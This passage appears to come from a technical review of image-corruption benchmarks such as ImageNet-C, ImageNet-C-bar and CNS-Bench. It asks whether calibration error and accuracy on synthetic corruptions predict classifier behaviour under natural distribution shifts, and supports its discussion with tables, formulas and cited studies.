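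The obvious defence is to publish a curve of ECE against severity instead of the mean. Users can then apply their own weights to the severities and see where a network starts to fail.

### Have the networks already met the corruptions?

Researchers usually remove the exact test corruptions from their training augmentation. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, argue that this isn't enough. They trained each CIFAR-10 network with one kind of augmentation and tested it on motion blur, which it had not seen in training. Geometric augmentations helped a lot, and colour changes didn't help at all. The training recipe overlays several altered copies of a picture, and slightly shifted copies look like blur when overlaid.

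To measure such resemblance, they describe each image transformation *t* by how it moves a network's internal features *φ*, averaged over a set of pictures *x*:

$$f(t) = \mathrm{mean}_x\,\bigl[\varphi(t(x)) - \varphi(x)\bigr]$$

The distance from an augmentation scheme to a corruption is then the distance from its closest sample *a* to the average of the corruption's samples *c*:

$$d = \min_{a} \,\bigl\lVert f(a) - \mathrm{mean}_c\, f(c) \bigr\rVert$$

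Mintun and colleagues use the closest sample because a network needs only a few similar examples to handle a corruption. When they trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, error on impulse noise stayed low until the mixture contained almost no impulse noise.

They built 512 schemes, one for each subset of nine basic transformations, and trained a network with each scheme. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the distance and the error had a rank correlation above 0.6, so schemes closer to a corruption generally gave lower error on it. Brightness was an exception.

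Next they made a new suite, ImageNet-C-bar, by writing 30 corruptions and keeping the ten that differed most from ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 had about the same error rate on both suites. The table gives error rates in per cent and the gain over ordinary training.

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
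| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylised images | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the training images. On ImageNet-C it ties with AugMix, but on the new suite it is four points worse and barely better than ordinary training. Five other networks, whose robustness doesn't come mainly from augmentation, showed no consistent loss on the new suite, so the suite isn't simply harder.

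Mintun and colleagues measured error rates, not calibration, but the same worry applies to calibration because several calibration methods also use images that resemble the test corruptions. Tomani and colleagues fit their calibrators on Gaussian noise, which is close to three of ImageNet-C's corruption types, and FGR trains on images filtered in the way JPEG compression filters them. FGR's gains are much larger on corruptions than on WILDS, as one would expect if resemblance between training images and test corruptions mattered.

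The premise is harder to defend for newer networks trained on web data, since web pictures already include blur, noise and compression. Li and colleagues measured the Fréchet distance between features of LAION images and features of two corruption suites, and found it was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for their own LAION-C. They also found that recent networks have similarly high scores on ImageNet-C but still differ widely on LAION-C. Natural test sets can have the same problem. Li and colleagues cite work showing that test sets defined by style, such as drawings, also overlap with LAION-400M.

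None of this matters if the deployment contains those same corruptions. A company that knows its cameras are noisy should train on noise, and can then fairly test on it. The inference fails when a good score on familiar corruptions is used as evidence about unfamiliar shifts. Mintun and colleagues found that robustness carries over between similar-looking transformations, and that broad schemes such as AugMix kept much of their gain. They suggest that resemblance may also explain why earlier studies reached different conclusions about whether corruption robustness helps on real images, since those studies used different corruptions and real images.

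### What corrupted images do better than natural ones

The strongest argument for corruption suites is that each corrupted image is paired with its clean original, so any rise in ECE can be attributed to the corruption. If ECE rises on images from a second hospital, the cause could be the scanner, the patients or the doctors who labelled the images.

Pairing also gives more precise estimates. For each picture, take 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and subtract the confidence. The average is the signed ECE. If this quantity has variance *σ*² on both sets and a correlation of *r* between a picture's clean and corrupted copies, the variance of the estimated change in signed ECE over *n* pictures per set is

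$$\frac{2\sigma^2(1-r)}{n} \;\text{ for pairs, and }\; \frac{2\sigma^2}{n} \;\text{ for separate pictures}$$

With a correlation of 0.6 within pairs, 4,000 pairs give the same precision as two separate sets of 10,000 images. A hospital with only a few hundred labelled images may be able to detect a change only by using pairs.

Synthetic corruptions also need no new labels. A hospital can corrupt its own labelled images before a new scanner arrives, whereas a natural test has to wait until someone has collected and labelled new images. Varying the severity also gives a dose-response curve, as in drug trials. If overconfidence rises with each doubling of the noise, that is stronger evidence that noise is the cause than a difference in ECE between two datasets would be.

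Taori and colleagues report some of the results most damaging to the proxy argument, but they warn against treating those results as a reason to stop research on corruptions. They consider corruptions worth studying even if robustness to them predicts nothing about existing natural test sets.

### The same questions for natural test sets

Natural test sets also have faults. ImageNet-A is the clearest case of selection bias, because it includes only pictures that ResNet-50 got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that among networks more accurate than ResNet-50, each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Later networks therefore improved quickly on a set that had been hard for earlier ones. Taori and colleagues compare it with Swag, a language test that also excluded questions existing models could answer. When Swag was published, the best model scored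 59%, against 85% for a human expert. Two months later, a new model, BERT, scored 86%.

In real shifts, several causes usually change at once. OOD-CV groups real photographs by a single difference, such as weather. Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the dataset's ordinary images, then compared the model's accuracy on the real weather photographs and on images with generated snow, rain and fog. Accuracy on the generated images stayed around 95% until the weather became quite heavy, and even then it remained above accuracy on the real photographs. They attribute the gap to other differences in the real photographs, such as image size, quality and noise. The generated weather may also be too mild, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

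Wrong labels distort calibration directly. Band and colleagues acknowledge that some of their retinal photographs have incorrect grades. Take a two-class classifier that is right 95% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.95. If 5% of the labels are wrong at random, its measured accuracy is

$$0.95 \times 0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.905$$

so a perfectly calibrated classifier appears overconfident by 4.5 points. A corruption suite inherits the wrong labels of its original set, but they affect the clean and corrupted copies alike, so part of the distortion drops out of the comparison. With two hospitals, one may simply have more careless labels than the other. ObjectNet has label problems as well, though Taori and colleagues note that a large drop in accuracy remains after allowing for them.

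The natural test sets also cover few of the kinds of shift that could affect a deployed system. Taori and colleagues tested 204 networks on only seven natural shifts, four of them made from video frames. None of the seven concerns how well a dataset represents different groups of people, and they caution that solving all seven would leave other shifts unsolved.

Camelyon17 raises a different concern, which involves batch normalisation. This step replaces each internal value *h* by (*h* − *μ*)/*σ*, where *μ* and *σ* are normally a mean and standard deviation stored during training. Suppose the stored mean is 2, the stored standard deviation is 1, and slides from a new hospital have values averaging 3. An average value from that hospital becomes +1, which the later layers learned to treat as high. Seligmann and colleagues replaced the stored statistics with ones computed from the batch of test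 images. This removed the whole gap in performance between the familiar hospitals and the new one, improved calibration, and made the results vary less between training runs.

So for this kind of network, the effect of one of the best-known natural shifts in medical imaging comes largely from two stored numbers per feature. The dataset's test hospital was also chosen because its slides looked the most different. Using averages from the test batch, however, makes each prediction depend on the other images in the batch, and a batch made up entirely of tumour images could lose part of the signal that marks them as tumours.

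### Choosing corruptions that predict natural robustness

One way to improve the proxy is to choose the corruptions better. In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) started with 40 candidates and measured how much each pair overlaps, meaning how much training on one protects against the other. Suppose an ordinary network keeps 40% of its accuracy under either of two corruptions. Training on the first raises this to 80% under the first and 60% under the second. The gain under the second is 20 points, half the 40 points that training on it directly would give. If the same holds in reverse, the overlap is 0.5.

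The researchers then grouped corruptions with similar patterns of overlap into six categories. Five have a fairly clear visual meaning: spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts such as noise, and colour. The sixth is mixed. To check the grouping, they measured how much accuracy 21 networks lost under each corruption. The average correlation between losses was 0.67 for corruptions in the same category and 0.10 for corruptions in different categories.

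They drew thousands of small suites at random from these categories and correlated the networks' losses on each suite with their losses on five natural sets. More categories helped. Six corruptions from six categories gave an average correlation of 0.716, while six from two categories gave 0.668. Equal numbers from each category helped, and so did more corruptions overall. The best design took three corruptions from each of the six categories:

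| Natural set | ImageNet-C | Three from each category |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 0.642 | 0.729 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.565 | 0.707 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.857 | 0.785 |
| ObjectNet | 0.807 | 0.796 |
| Sketches | 0.641 | 0.725 |
| Average | 0.702 | 0.748 |

The new suites predict losses on drawings and renditions better but losses on ImageNetV2 worse. An average improvement of 0.046 with 21 networks is small. Laugros and colleagues also developed their design rules on the same five natural sets they used for the final comparison, so the gain might shrink on a sixth set.

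Laugros and colleagues found a correlation of 0.857 between ImageNet-C and ImageNetV2, while Taori and colleagues reported 0.24 for a similar comparison. The results probably differ in part because Taori and colleagues removed the effect of ordinary accuracy, while Laugros and colleagues correlated raw losses. Laugros and colleagues checked that their networks had comparable accuracy, but the networks ranged from ResNet-18 to a very large ResNeXt with extra pretraining data, and more accurate networks tend to lose less on both kinds of image. The high correlation of raw losses is therefore weaker support for corruption suites than it seems.

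### Newer suites, and which of them anyone has tested for calibration

In *PixMix*, Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021) mixed training pictures with fractals and other intricate patterns. This halved calibration error on ImageNet-C and cut it by 14.9 percentage points on ImageNet-C-bar, whose corruptions were chosen to differ from the usual ones. The training patterns could still resemble those corruptions. ImageNet-C-bar includes plasma and Perlin noise, cloud-like patterns with detail at several scales, which may look more like fractals than anything in ImageNet-C does. The distance that Mintun and colleagues devised could settle whether they do.

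The same study shows why a test of accuracy can't replace a test of calibration. Its calibration measure squares the gaps before averaging and then takes the root, so large gaps count for more than in ECE. On the CIFAR-100 tests, in per cent:

| Training | Error on corrupted images | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50.0 | 31.2 |
| Mixup | 48.0 | 13.0 |
| AugMix | 35.4 | 18.8 |
| PixMix | 30.5 | 8.1 |

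Mixup hardly reduces the error rate but more than halves the calibration error. AugMix is far more accurate than Mixup but worse calibrated. A suite that predicts accuracy in deployment could still lead someone to choose the worse-calibrated of the two.

Kar and colleagues designed their 3D corruptions to be more realistic. They estimate the depth of each point in a photograph and use it to place blur, fog and light. When a full 3D model of the scene is available, they also vary viewpoint and occlusion. To test realism, they compared their out-of-focus images with ones made in Adobe After Effects, a professional editing program. A network's errors on the two sets had a correlation of 0.80, higher than when ImageNet-C's defocus blur was compared with the After Effects images. However, the network estimated surface orientation, and the After Effects images are also synthetic. On ImageNet, networks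 ranked similarly under 3D and ordinary corruptions, with some exceptions. One noise-based training method beat AugMix on ImageNet-C but only matched it on the 3D version. Kar and colleagues compared these networks by error rate, not calibration.

Image generators go furthest towards realism. Dünkel and colleagues trained small add-ons to the generator Stable Diffusion, one for each class and shift. If *θ* stands for the generator's weights and *θ*<sub>shift</sub> for the add-on, the images come from

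$$\theta^* = \theta + s\,\theta_{\text{shift}}$$

Raising *s* adds more snow, or more of a cartoon style, while the scene stays roughly the same. The benchmark therefore keeps the severity curve, and it also includes changes that no simple formula can make. It has 14 shifts, 100 ImageNet classes and about 192,000 images.

Generated images bring problems that matter more for calibration than for rankings by accuracy. A strong shift can erase the object, which makes the label wrong, and a confident prediction may then be counted as an error. Dünkel and colleagues filter out such images automatically, and in a user study about 1% of the remaining images didn't show their class. But in a check on hand-labelled images, the filter also removed 12% of the good ones. It probably removed hard images more often than easy ones, which would make classifiers look less overconfident. When the generator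 adds snow, it may also change other things in the image. Like LAION-C, the benchmark has so far been used to compare classifiers by accuracy.

*Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports ECE for one other synthetic suite, whose distortions are learned rather than fixed by formula, and compares it with ECE on ImageNet-C and several natural sets. Classifiers were consistently overconfident on the learned images. This overconfidence is partly built in, because the training objective rewards distortions on which an ensemble's members agree and are confident, much as errors are built into ImageNet-A.

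| Suite | Fault it addresses | Tested against natural images? | Tested for calibration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection by Laugros and colleagues | Unbalanced averages | Yes, by loss of accuracy on five sets | No |
| ImageNet-C-bar | Resemblance to training images | No | Yes |
| 3D common corruptions | Unrealistic, uniform damage | Against After Effects images | No |
| CNS-Bench | Unrealistic damage, few severities | Yes, by accuracy on real weather photographs | No |
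| LAION-C | Resemblance to web images | No | No |
| Learned distortions | Suites that are too easy | ECE listed beside natural sets | Yes, but built to produce confident answers |

No one has shown that ECE on any suite in the table predicts ECE under natural shift better than ECE on ImageNet-C does. Researchers could adapt the method of Laugros and colleagues to find such a suite. They would replace each network's loss of accuracy with its rise in ECE, adjust for ordinary accuracy, and hold out some natural sets for a final check. They would also need to include ensembles and recalibrated networks, because the 21 networks in the original study differ mainly in architecture and training.
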